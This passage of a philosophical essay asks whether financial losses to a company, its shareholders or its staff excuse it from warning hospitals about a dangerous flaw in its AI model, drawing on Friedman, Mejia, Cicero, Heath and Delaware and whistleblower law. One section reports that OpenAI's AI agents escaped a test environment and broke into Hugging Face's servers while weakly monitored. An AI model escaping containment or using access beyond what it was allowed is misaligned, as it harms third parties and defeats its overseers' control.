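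Dunfee's benchmark can't serve as a cap here, partly because he meant it as a floor. It is also a record of giving, and companies keep no similar record of revenue they have given up by warning people. A substitute could be based on what past warnings cost the company and its industry, but an industry that had always kept quiet would then have a cap of zero. The drug companies' situation was also different. They hadn't caused AIDS, and without some limit the need could have taken everything they had. The example company would be warning people about its own product, which has a limited number of hazards to warn about. Collins and Lawford-Smith say that the duty not to cause harm constrains how any agent conducts its operations, and a duty to warn about one's own product is closer to that duty than to charity.

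The 50 expected deaths are also far too few to count as a catastrophe in Dunfee's sense, but that doesn't excuse the company from warning. Dunfee set his threshold high to exclude the ordinary needs that companies meet through charity, and a company's duties about its own dangerous products don't depend on how many people are starving or ill elsewhere.

According to de los Reyes, the philosopher Wim Dubbink has objected that Dunfee turns rescue into a kind of voluntary tax. Someone who comes across an emergency has to ask what needs doing here and now, and if all that's needed is money, there's no reason why only the best-placed company should pay. The objection is even stronger for warnings, because hospitals need to know about the hazard and no donation can substitute for telling them.

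Publishing a limit on warnings also has a different effect from publishing a limit on aid. In a talk reported by the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, Nien-hê Hsieh applied Scanlon's rescue principle to the same drug companies. He thought that aid based on rescue has a built-in limit and never requires a firm to change its purpose, and he suggested that companies specify their limit before they offer help. A drug company can do this without embarrassment. Merck, for example, committed $50 million to an AIDS programme in Botswana. But if the example company announced that it would warn hospitals of any danger unless the warning cost more than $50 million, hospitals would learn that it might conceal the hazards that mattered most to its business.

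A limit like Dunfee's makes more sense for help that goes beyond the warning. The company could send engineers to hospitals to secure their software, which could go on for years. It seems reasonable for the company to set a budget for this work and stop when the money runs out.

De los Reyes thinks the intuition behind Dunfee's formula is that a company should do what it can afford, once managers have considered everyone with a stake in the company. He gives no method for calculating what a company can afford. But affordability is a much better standard for warnings than past donations are, and a company that loses 1 percent of its value can presumably afford the loss.

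### A warning that would bankrupt the company

A company cannot afford a warning that would destroy it. For example, a start-up might have the same hazard in its model and the same 50 expected deaths, but be worth only $500 million, all of which it would lose by warning.

| | Example company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the warning | $200 billion | $500 million |
| Cost of the warning | $2 billion | $500 million |
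| Share of value lost | 1 percent | 100 percent |
| Cost per death prevented | $40 million | $10 million |

The start-up loses everything, but it gives up only a quarter as much per death as the example company. For people, the share of their money they lose matters a great deal, because someone's last thousand dollars pays for food and rent. A company has no such needs, and when it fails, its creditors take what is left, its staff look for other jobs, and another firm may buy the model. So the start-up has a better excuse than the example company only if its failure is bad in itself, or bad for people in some way that the $500 million doesn't include.

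The argument that a company's ceasing to exist is bad in itself relies on parity between companies and people. A person may save her own life rather than the lives of two strangers, so perhaps a company may save its own existence. Silver's company that outlasts all its members seems to have something to lose that isn't theirs. But suppose the start-up closed and no one connected with it was worse off: the staff found equally good work on similar projects, the investors got their money back, and the customers got an equivalent product. It's hard to see what there would be to regret. One might still regret the end of an ancient monastery even if all the monks were happy elsewhere, but one might equally regret the loss of an ancient building, which isn't an agent.

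Silver himself says that companies don't fear death and may quickly agree to be taken over and broken up at the right price. A company that would agree to this can't claim that its survival matters to it as a person's life matters to that person.

Sepinwall's notes describe a related dispute about rights. Joel Feinberg thought that an interest can support a right only if we have reason to protect it for the sake of the being that has it. Joseph Raz thought that whatever explains why companies exist also explains how they can have rights. Companies exist largely because they are useful to people, so even on Raz's view, any right the start-up has probably depends on what its failure would do to its staff, investors and customers.

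Founders could also easily manufacture a bankruptcy excuse, because they decide how much money to put into a company and whether to insure it. They could place each model in a separate subsidiary with just enough cash to operate, so that any serious warning would bankrupt the subsidiary. People can't make themselves more vulnerable to death in a similar way to reduce their duties.

Dunfee's exception for financial exigency raises a similar problem. According to de los Reyes, Dunfee's example was Merck, which Dunfee thought might be unable to keep contributing as much as it had because of its liability over the painkiller Vioxx. Patients had sued Merck for failing to warn them that the drug could cause heart attacks. Such financial trouble may be a fair reason for a company to donate less to charity, but if it also excused silence about a hazard, a company that had concealed one danger could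 cite the resulting lawsuits as a reason to conceal the next.

### Safe AI and profit as central aims

Under the parity argument, a company may protect its central aims, and for most companies profit is a means to something else. The $400 million in lost sales and the $1 billion in liability would then matter only if they put that aim at risk, and a 1 percent loss doesn't. Silver says that a company run openly for the benefit of shareholders has values too, so profit might be that company's central aim. But treating the company like a person would do little to excuse it, because a man whose deepest project is getting rich has as strong a duty to wade into the pond as anyone else.

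A frontier AI company is more likely to say that its central aim is to build safe AI. That is a better aim than profit, and the company would have to abandon it if it went bankrupt. But the aim could be either for the world to have safe AI or for this particular company to build it. If the aim is for the world to have safe AI, it doesn't matter who builds it, and the company's failure sets the aim back only if its replacement is less careful. That may be the case, but then the company is appealing to benefits for everyone else, which it can do without having any prerogative. If the aim is for this particular company to build safe AI, it is more like a personal project, and a prerogative could protect it. But a company isn't building safe AI if it lets attackers disable hospital software because a warning would slow the company down.

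## The view that the loss belongs to shareholders and staff

Even if a company has no life of its own to protect, its shareholders and employees do, and they can lose savings, bonuses or jobs if it issues a warning. Managers can therefore defend silence without appealing to the company's own interests, by arguing that the $2 billion belongs to other people who never agreed to give it up.

### Friedman on other people's money

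In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman gave this defence its best-known form. He argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who does more than law and custom require, for instance by holding down prices to fight inflation, lowers the shareholders' returns and so spends their money. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he thought only people chosen through a political process should do. He also doubted that executives would spend the money well, since someone who is good at running a company may not know how to reduce inflation or how much of the cost his shareholders should bear.

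These doubts are much weaker when the company spends the money on a warning. The example company's engineers understand the flaw in their model better than any official does, and nobody has to work out the company's fair share, because only the company can give the warning. Friedman's democratic argument was that executives who favour a cause should persuade their fellow citizens to pass a law, rather than use company money to get round the voters. That argument is also weaker here, because citizens can't vote on a hazard that nobody has told them about.

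One of Friedman's examples is harder to set aside. He said that an executive spends other people's money if he reduces pollution by more than the law requires and the company's own interests justify. A factory makes its own smoke, much as the example company made its own model, so Friedman evidently didn't think shareholders should have to pay to solve a problem just because their company caused it. He might also have said that warnings should be required by law, and that companies shouldn't spend shareholders' money on them until they are. But people can usually see smoke and demand a law against it, while the hospitals don't know that they need a law.

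Friedman had no objection to a sole proprietor who gives up profits for a good cause, since the money is his own. Suppose one woman owned the whole example company. The warning would cost her 1 percent of a $200 billion fortune, and few people would think she could let 50 patients die to avoid that loss. If she sold half of her shares to the public the next day, it would be odd if the sale released the company from having to warn anybody, because the buyers would need a right to stay silent that she never had.

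### Duties that pass from shareholders to managers

The business ethicist Santiago Mejia has developed this thought into a reply to Friedman. He doesn't dispute shareholder primacy, the view that managers act for the shareholders and should mainly try to increase the value of their shares. But in *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy* (2019), he argues that anyone who acts for another person takes on some of that person's duties along with their interests. A man can't get out of saving the drowning child by sending his chauffeur past the pond. Managers should therefore ask what shareholders would want if they behaved as morality requires.

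Mejia defends the assumption that shareholders would do their duty by saying that he is describing what they are entitled to ask for, not predicting what they will ask for. Even if most of the example company's shareholders would rather keep the hazard secret, they can't vote to give managers a permission that no shareholder has. The reply also applies to Friedman's comparison to a tax, which he said an executive imposes only when he spends money differently from how the shareholders would have spent it. Shareholders who did their duty would have paid for the warning themselves.

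But Mejia doesn't think every duty passes to the managers. He calls Friedman's view a minimal version of shareholder primacy, because it requires little more than obeying the law, keeping contracts and avoiding fraud and coercion. Maximal versions give managers all the duties that shareholders have. He rejects these too, because he thinks each shareholder should make his own choice about charity. One may want to help children and another the elderly, and a rich one ought to give more than a poor one. A manager who donates for all of them takes that choice away. So managers needn't give to charity on the shareholders' behalf unless the shareholders have agreed, for example by voting for it or buying shares in a company that advertises its donations.

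Mejia (2021), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?*, distinguishes discretion from latitude in order to separate charity from rescue. Discretion is the freedom to decline to help on a particular occasion because one would rather do something else. Latitude is the freedom to choose whom to help, how and when. Someone can have discretion but little latitude. Suppose you overhear a foreigner asking for directions in a language that only you understand. You have discretion because you may sometimes walk on, though never helping anyone would be callous. But once you decide to help, you have little left to choose, because he needs directions now. Someone who has decided to cook dinner for a neighbour with a new baby has more latitude, since this week or next would do equally well.

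Mejia illustrates a duty without discretion or latitude with an example adapted from the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson. An earthquake leaves thousands of people in need of blood. Only one company, a very profitable multinational, has a network of medical workers who know the difficult terrain, and it can deliver the blood at little cost or risk. A shareholder could donate a pint of his own blood, but he couldn't get it to the victims in time. The shareholders can rescue the victims only through their company, so its managers must do so on their behalf.

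| Duty | Discretion to decline this time | Latitude in whom to help and how | Must managers fulfil it for shareholders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | Yes | Yes | No, unless shareholders have agreed |
| Giving a trusted supplier more time after a flood | Yes | Little | Yes, but not on every occasion |
| Supplying blood after the earthquake | No | Little or none | Yes |

### Whether a warning leaves any discretion

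The duty to warn of a hazard leaves a company very little latitude. The example company can choose the wording, and whether to phone the hospitals before it publishes anything or publish at once. But it has to tell these hospitals about this flaw before attackers exploit it. The shareholders can't do so, because they don't know about the flaw. The duty therefore passes to the managers by Mejia's reasoning, whether or not it leaves them any discretion.

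Mejia names four features that together explain why nobody may walk past the pond: the victim faces grave harm, the sacrifice is minor, the rescuer can help, and she is uniquely well placed to help. The example company's case plainly has all of these features except perhaps the minor sacrifice. Mejia says that a rescue may become discretionary if it involves "significant legal or reputational risks". Half of the example company's loss is expected legal liability, so a company lawyer might well read that remark as permission to keep quiet.

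But under shareholder primacy, only the shareholders' sacrifice matters, and the $1 billion liability comes to 50 cents a share. In the earthquake case, Mejia infers that the sacrifice is minor for the shareholders because it is minor for the company. That inference is safe there, but a loss that is large for a company can still be small for each of its owners, and if Berkey is right, their small losses don't add up to one large complaint. Even the shareholders of the $500 million start-up, which a warning would destroy, may not sacrifice much if each of them invested only a hundredth of their savings in it.

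Suppose the duty were discretionary all the same. The company still couldn't keep quiet about one hazard after another, any more than a person may ignore every lost foreigner. And it isn't clear how managers would use discretion that belongs to thousands of shareholders with different inclinations. Mejia considers asking the shareholders, imagining what they would want, and favouring the kinds of help that also serve the company's financial goals. None of these works well for warnings:

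- A public company can't hold a vote on whether to reveal a hazard without revealing it. Shareholders could at most approve a general policy in advance.
- Managers who try to imagine what shareholders want often end up imagining people like themselves, as Mejia admits. In this case those would be people whose bonuses depend on this year's sales.
- If managers favour warnings that suit the company's finances, they will give the cheap ones and withhold the expensive ones. Mejia himself says that a grave enough need can override the financial goals.

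Mejia's framework may also be too lenient for this case, because it concerns helping people whose troubles the company didn't cause. He treats a company's duty to repair damage it caused and profited from as a matter of justice, which is outside his subject. A company warning about its own product is more like a driver shouting that his brakes have failed than like someone delivering blood.

### What a fall in the share price adds

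The fall in a company's share price already reflects its lost sales, smaller lead and legal claims. A board that lists the damage to shareholders as a fourth reason for silence is therefore counting the same loss twice. For the example company, this would turn a $2 billion loss into $4 billion, even though the shares fall by only $1 each and someone with 100 shares loses $100.

The price can also fall by more than the cost of the warning without investors panicking, because the warning reveals a loss that the company had already suffered. The example company might have faced a further $1 billion in expected losses from the hazard even if it stayed silent. If investors didn't know this, the shares would trade at $100 when they were worth $99.50. A warning that costs another $2 billion would bring them down to $98.50. Only $1 of that $1.50 fall is a cost of warning, because the other 50 cents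 reflects the loss that existed before the warning. However far its share price falls after bad news about safety, a company can't count the whole fall as a cost of telling the truth.

Silence may not protect shareholders as a group. If the hazard comes to light next year, shareholders who sold before then will have passed the loss to whoever bought their shares. Managers who say they are keeping quiet for the shareholders' sake would then be protecting those who sell soon at the expense of those who hold or buy.

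Many shareholders also own shares in other companies. The example company loses 30 cents a share because its lead shrinks, and part of that probably goes to its rivals. An index fund that owns all of them gets some of it back, so for a saver with such a fund, the warning costs less than $1 a share.

### What Delaware law lets directors do

Corporate law gives directors more room to issue a costly warning than managers sometimes claim. Most large American companies are Delaware corporations, whose directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. But under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company's interests. A judge won't overturn a decision merely because she would have made a different one. Shareholders who sued the example company's board over the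 lost $2 billion would have to rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the decision or hadn't looked at the facts. The board could answer that hospitals prefer to buy from companies that tell them about dangers, and that concealment might have led to larger claims.

Boards of ordinary companies do need an answer of this kind. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a measure that the directors of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had adopted to protect its community-minded culture from a minority shareholder. The directors hadn't shown that the measure served the company's value for its shareholders. A board that publicly said it didn't care what a warning cost the shareholders might therefore be exposing itself to a legal challenge. Friedman complained that companies present self-interest as social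 responsibility, but a Delaware company's board that wants to warn for the public's sake may have some reason to present the warning as good for shareholders.

Ignoring a hazard carries a legal risk for directors too. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell after the company's contaminated ice cream killed three people. The shareholder claimed that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

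Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, states on its opening pages that the company has this legal form. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Hospital patients at risk from one of its models would clearly be among the people affected, so directors who warned the hospitals could cite the patients' safety directly, without having to explain how the warning helped the share price. OpenAI also turned its business into a public benefit corporation, in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation.

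The balancing duty lets directors who want to help patients give the warning, but it probably wouldn't make reluctant directors do so. Delaware's statute protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Patients can't sue to enforce the duty. Only shareholders can, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

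Investors in such a company can hardly say that nobody told them. Friedman himself allowed that the owners of a business may want something other than profit, and that the manager should then pursue it. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives the company's valuation, and Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the offer price as $83 a share. At that valuation, a warning that cost $2 billion would take away about 0.13 percent of the company's value, or 11 cents on an $83 share. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal form might lead some investors to discount the stock. Any investor who got a discount for that reason has already received compensation for the risk.

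It is less clear how much Anthropic's investors have agreed to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, complained that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. If he is right, investors know that Anthropic has a mission but may not expect it to cost them much. They might have a fair complaint if the company gave up half its value for the public good without having told them it might. A loss of 0.13 percent needs much less notice, and on Mejia's argument it doesn't need their consent at all, since shareholders in an ordinary company have the same duty to rescue.

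The people with the most control over Anthropic don't get it from a financial stake. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and a single founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. Neither that share nor the trust's shares carry economic rights. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So if Anthropic's board kept quiet about a hazard, it couldn't easily claim that outside shareholders had forced it to.

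### What employees stand to lose

Employees often have much more at stake than someone with 100 shares. Technology companies pay their staff partly in shares, which staff can't always sell. Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of theirs on the company's first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Such an employee may have most of her wealth in one company. If an engineer at the example company owns 20,000 shares, the warning costs her $20,000 out of $2 million. If she instead has options to buy shares at $98, the warning halves her expected profit on each share, from $2 to $1.

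These are real losses, and an engineer, unlike the company, has a prerogative to give her own losses extra weight. But that falls far short of excusing her for leaving 50 people to die. The first engineer still has 99 percent of her shareholding. The second has lost half of hers, but she accepted a risky form of pay.

Losing a job is more serious, because it can also mean losing a home, health insurance or the right to stay in the country. But a company, unlike a lone rescuer, can move the loss to people who can bear it more easily. Suppose lost sales lead the example company to cut 500 jobs. It could pay each person $400,000, or $200 million in total, to cover a long search for work. The warning would then cost $1.10 a share instead of $1, before subtracting the wages that the company no longer pays. It would be strange to let 50 patients die to save 500 people from ruin when another 10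 cents a share would save them from it.

Some personal costs also come with the role. A head of security who spends three bad weeks answering calls from frightened hospital staff is doing her job, much as a firefighter is when the alarm goes off at night. Chief executives may fear that shareholders will dismiss them over a warning, and Friedman thought shareholders would fire managers who spent shareholders' money too freely. But someone who accepts the power to decide whether thousands of strangers learn about a danger also accepts some risk of being dismissed for a good decision.

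### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who talk about hazards against their employer's wishes may lose the most personally. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said publicly that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two of the three researchers had worked on the investigation of the break-in.

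NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the researchers' accounts. Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigation, wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had never shared its intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext.

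OpenAI denied all this and said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and didn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. If they leaked the designs of a powerful model, dismissing them could be reasonable and might even protect the public. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right.

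Their former colleagues can't easily tell either. The researchers said the dismissals had a chilling effect. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, because an engineer who doesn't know what she is allowed to say may say much less than the rules permit. If she thinks that phoning an outside evaluator carries a one-in-ten chance of losing a job worth $1 million to her, the call has an expected cost of $100,000. A clear written rule about what staff may tell evaluators could remove most of that cost without revealing any secrets.

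Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter dated 29 October, to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Citing *The New York Times*, the letter also says that months before the break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, the employees had used the proper channel and it hadn't worked.

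OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that it had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said that his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days, the company told former employees that it wouldn't take their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

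Legal protection has improved since then. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI companies to retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate, but not reports to an outside evaluator, a newspaper or a hospital.

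A risk counts as catastrophic under the Act only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Fifty attacks that each killed one patient would not meet the casualty threshold, but a one-in-twenty chance of a single attack that killed 1,000 would, although the expected number of deaths is the same. The Act also covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that criminals direct step by step may fall outside it. An engineer at the example company therefore couldn't be at all sure that the Act protected her.

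The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its staff have this protection too. The Act would cover an employee who reasonably believed that her company was deceiving investors about a hazard, but an employee concerned only for the patients would need some other law.

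Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Karl Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, similarly treats OpenAI's dismissals as evidence of the risks of self-policing. That conclusion doesn't depend entirely on whose account of the dismissals is true, because even if OpenAI acted properly this time, the employer still decides which disclosures are a breach of trust.

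### Personal costs that the company imposes

Suppose the example company's managers say they can't warn the hospitals because the engineer who found the flaw would lose her job. If she would lose it only because they would dismiss her, they can avoid this cost by keeping her on. The cost of a duty is the cost of the least expensive acceptable way to fulfil it. If a man could take off his dinner jacket before wading into the pond, he can't count the price of the jacket as part of the cost of the rescue.

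A company might cite the need to enforce its confidentiality rules to keep its secrets, but that need doesn't apply to a warning the company itself issues, because the rules exist for its benefit and it can waive them. Enforcement can justify dismissing someone who gives model designs to an outsider. An engineer who sends hospitals a notice that her employer has approved, however, hasn't broken any rule.

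The same loss can excuse the employee. Speaking out could have cost someone in Kokotajlo's position most of his family's wealth, far more than a slight or even a moderate sacrifice. OpenAI could end the threat by sending its former staff a message, and eventually did. A company that makes it expensive for its staff to speak therefore gives them an excuse for silence but gains none itself. It also becomes responsible for more of what follows, since one of them might otherwise have warned the hospitals.

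People outside the company cause some of the harm to its staff. Strangers may harass the engineer whose name appears on the warning, and future employers may regard her as a troublemaker. The company can't prevent all of this, but it can pay for her lawyer, guarantee her salary and publish the warning under its own name instead of hers.

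## The view that profits from customers' ignorance never count

Shareholders and staff can lose money when a company gives a warning, but that doesn't show they had a right to the money. Suppose a grocer discovers that his scales read 5 percent too heavy. Repairing them will cost him $200 a week in takings, but this loss doesn't excuse him from repairing them, because he was never entitled to the $200. More generally, according to the entitlement principle, a loss can excuse someone from a duty only if they were entitled to keep what they lose. If a company has no right to sales that informed customers would refuse, neither it nor its shareholders can cite the loss of those sales as a reason for hiding a hazard.

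### Cicero's grain merchant and house seller

The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Officiis* (44 BC, English translation 1913), imagines an honest merchant who brings a large cargo of grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine. On the way he saw other ships carrying grain to the island, which the Rhodians don't know about. Suppose they would pay 10 coins a sack today but only 4 if they knew, and the merchant has 1,000 sacks. Telling them would cost him 6,000 coins, all of it money he could make only from their ignorance.

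Cicero sets out an argument between two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Diogenes thinks a seller must declare any defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent his goods, but may otherwise get the best price he can. In his view, the merchant wronged no one, because he brought his grain, offered it for sale and charged no more than his competitors. Antipater replies that people are born to serve society, so the merchant ought to treat the community's interest as his own. Diogenes then distinguishes concealing something from not revealing it. He says he isn't concealing the nature of the gods from people when he doesn't explain it to them, even though knowing it would do them more good than knowing the price of wheat. He adds that if fellowship rules out all private advantage, we shouldn't sell things but give them away.

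In Cicero's other case, a man sells a house that people believe to be healthy. Only he knows that it is unsanitary, has vermin in all the bedrooms, and may collapse because its timber is unsound. Antipater says that keeping quiet here is worse than refusing to give a traveller directions, because the seller is leading the buyer astray. Diogenes answers that nobody forced the buyer to buy, that the buyer could use his own judgment, and that it would be absurd for an auctioneer to advertise a house as unsanitary.

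Cicero decides against both sellers. He says silence becomes concealment when someone tries, for his own profit, to keep others from learning what it is in their interest to know. A company that hides a hazard to protect its sales fits this description. Cicero also goes further than the entitlement principle, because he thinks wrongdoing never benefits anyone, so the merchant who speaks up loses nothing worth having. One can accept the principle without believing this, since the 6,000 coins may be a real loss and still not excuse the merchant's silence.

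The house is a closer match for a dangerous AI model than the grain is, because the house seller hides a fault in the product itself rather than news about the market. Diogenes's rule also gives a silent company less support here than it seems to, because it leaves the law to decide which defects a seller must declare. Cicero reports that Roman law came to make sellers of land and buildings pay for any defect they knew about and didn't mention, so a Roman seller who followed Diogenes's rule would have had to mention the timber. In one case the augurs, priests who looked for omens, had ordered a man to pull down the parts of his house that blocked their view. He sold the house without telling the buyer about the order, and the judge, Marcus Cato, made him cover the buyer's loss.

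### Heath's market failures approach

Diogenes assumes that sellers may profit from their goods. The philosopher Joseph Heath tries to explain why, and his explanation also limits how they may do it. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue 2024) describes his market failures approach, which starts from Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Economists have proved that markets reach this state under ideal conditions when firms maximise profit and consumers buy what they prefer. Heath therefore allows companies to compete in ways that would be wrong elsewhere. But this permission depends on markets working as they should, so he forbids managers to exploit market failures, the situations in which markets don't produce efficient outcomes.

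A fault that only the seller knows about is a standard market failure. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a product in good condition but only $60 for one with a certain fault, and the seller won't accept less than $70. If both know about the fault, there is no sale, but if only the seller knows, he might get $90. He then gains $20 and the buyer loses $30, so together they are $10 worse off than without the sale. An argument that permits profit because markets benefit people can't justify keeping that $20. *Moving Beyond Market Failure*, a paper critical of Heath, notes that he groups exploiting such gaps in information with forming cartels.

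Diogenes leaves the matter to the law, but *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of Heath's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Heath thinks markets need self-restraint as well as regulation. The example company would have a further reason for restraint, because the danger to patients is a negative externality, a harm to people who never bought the model and whose risk isn't reflected in its price.

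Some critics, such as Steinberg (2017) in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, doubt that an ideal market can guide anyone in a real one. An honest warning might, for instance, reduce efficiency by sending customers to a rival whose model has a worse, undisclosed flaw. But this objection does little to help a company that wants to keep its sales. If efficiency can't justify Heath's restrictions in real markets, it can't justify his permission to seek profit there either, and the company needs another argument that it is entitled to the money.

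Endörfer and Larue add that both standards available to Heath are unattractive. Requiring managers to make only efficient deals would ask too much of them, because they don't know enough to do it. Heath's alternative for real markets is that both sides should gain from a deal, which Endörfer and Larue consider too lenient. But even this standard would rule out most of the sales that a warning would lose. A customer who cancels after understanding a hazard has usually concluded that the product isn't worth its price, so she wasn't gaining from the deal. The exception is a customer who was gaining but now sees that a rival's product is better value. Endörfer and Larue's own proposal would rule out many of those sales too, because it forbids companies to exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm.

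### Murphy's question about the baseline

Many of the lost sales are a loss only compared with what the company would earn by staying silent, not with what it would earn if customers knew the facts. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Liam Murphy (2000) argues that complaints about excessive demands do little more than affirm the status quo. People usually measure a demand from what they have now, but what they have now depends on rules about property, tax and honest dealing, so anyone who complains on this basis assumes those rules are right. Likewise, a company that says a warning will cost it $400 million in sales assumes that it may leave its customers uninformed.

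Murphy draws a sceptical conclusion instead of recommending the other baseline. In a passage that Sobel quotes in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Murphy says that moral and political concerns shape our lives so thoroughly that we seem to have no independent perspective from which to examine their impact. If he is right, nobody can say how much a duty takes from someone without already having a view about what that person should have.

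Sobel describes Murphy's proposal for measuring moral demands, which is to look at the net effect on a person when everyone, including that person, does what morality requires. If every company had to warn about hazards, the example company would lose $400 million in sales from its own warning, but it would also hear about flaws in the software and chips it buys. If those warnings saved it $150 million, the requirement would cost it only $250 million. This measures the effect of a general rule, so it is more useful against a company that objects to the whole duty than against one that wants a single exception. Sobel would also count what people lose when a rule permits others not to help them. Permission to hide hazards would then be costly even for the company that wants it, because its suppliers could hide hazards too.

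### Trade secrets and costly research

Some profits from other people's ignorance seem legitimate. An AI company needn't tell customers how it trained its model, even if a few of them would build their own once they knew. A mining company may pay $5 million for a survey that finds copper under a farm, and make an offer for the farm without mentioning the copper. If it had to tell the farmer first, he could raise his price until the survey was no longer worth paying for, and nobody would look for copper. Cicero describes a buyer, Quintus Scaevola, who did speak up. When the owner of a farm named his price, Scaevola said the farm was worth more and paid him an extra 100,000 sesterces. Cicero calls this honest, but most people would probably think it generous too.

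The grain merchant's case is somewhere in between. He learned about the other ships just by passing them, but the hope of high prices may be why merchants reach a starving island so quickly. Someone could reasonably side with Diogenes about the grain and with Antipater about the house.

A defender of the entitlement principle can accept all this by applying the principle only to sales that depend on customers being wrong about what they are buying. Because a trade secret concerns how a company makes its product rather than what the product can do to people, the example company can tell hospitals which software is at risk and how to protect it without explaining how it trained the model. If a warning did have to reveal a valuable design, the principle would give no reason to ignore the company's loss.

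Costly research is a harder problem, because companies also spend money looking for hazards. Suppose the example company pays $20 million to test its model for dangers, while a rival tests nothing and so has nothing to disclose. If the company must give up $300 million in sales because of what it finds, it may test less thoroughly next time. But the mining survey benefits the public whether or not the farmer hears about the copper first, because somebody digs it up, while a safety test is useful only if somebody acts on the result. A company that quietly repairs a flaw has done some good, but only a warning would prevent the 50 deaths in the example. Requiring every company to test its models would be a better remedy than letting those that do keep the results secret.

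### Whether the principle is circular

The entitlement principle still faces the objection that it is circular. The company may lack a right to the sales only because it had a duty to warn, and whether it had that duty may depend on whether the lost sales count as a cost.

Sobel points out that someone who makes a lot of promises can't complain that having to keep them makes morality demanding. Yet a moral theory might claim, unreasonably, that taking up philosophy obliges a person to give away most of their income, and philosophers would be right to complain. Antipater would say that selling a product creates an obligation to reveal its dangers, much as making a promise creates an obligation to keep it. Diogenes would say that, where the law is silent, the seller's obligation is as imaginary as the philosopher's obligation to give away income.

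The best reply is that the company owes patients a warning because they may die, and has a separate duty to deal honestly with customers because it takes their money. To see that the duties are separate, imagine that the hidden fault endangers nobody and merely makes the model half as accurate as customers believe. Most people would still think that the company shouldn't keep those customers by hiding the fault. So the reason it isn't entitled to the sales doesn't depend on its duty to warn patients, and the argument isn't circular. Diogenes might disagree about the inaccurate model too, but that dispute is about honest trade, and people can settle it without first deciding what companies owe to patients.

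The argument would become circular again if the duty of honest dealing lapsed whenever it became expensive. It clearly doesn't lapse in the case of the grocer's scales, since nobody asks how much they were earning him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of someone who can gain financially only by lying and so must pass up the gain. But it also reports that philosophers disagree about such duties. Some think that costs to oneself have no weight against them, while others think that these costs have weight but seldom enough. Keeping quiet is also less clearly wrong than lying. So profits from customers' ignorance may count for a little.

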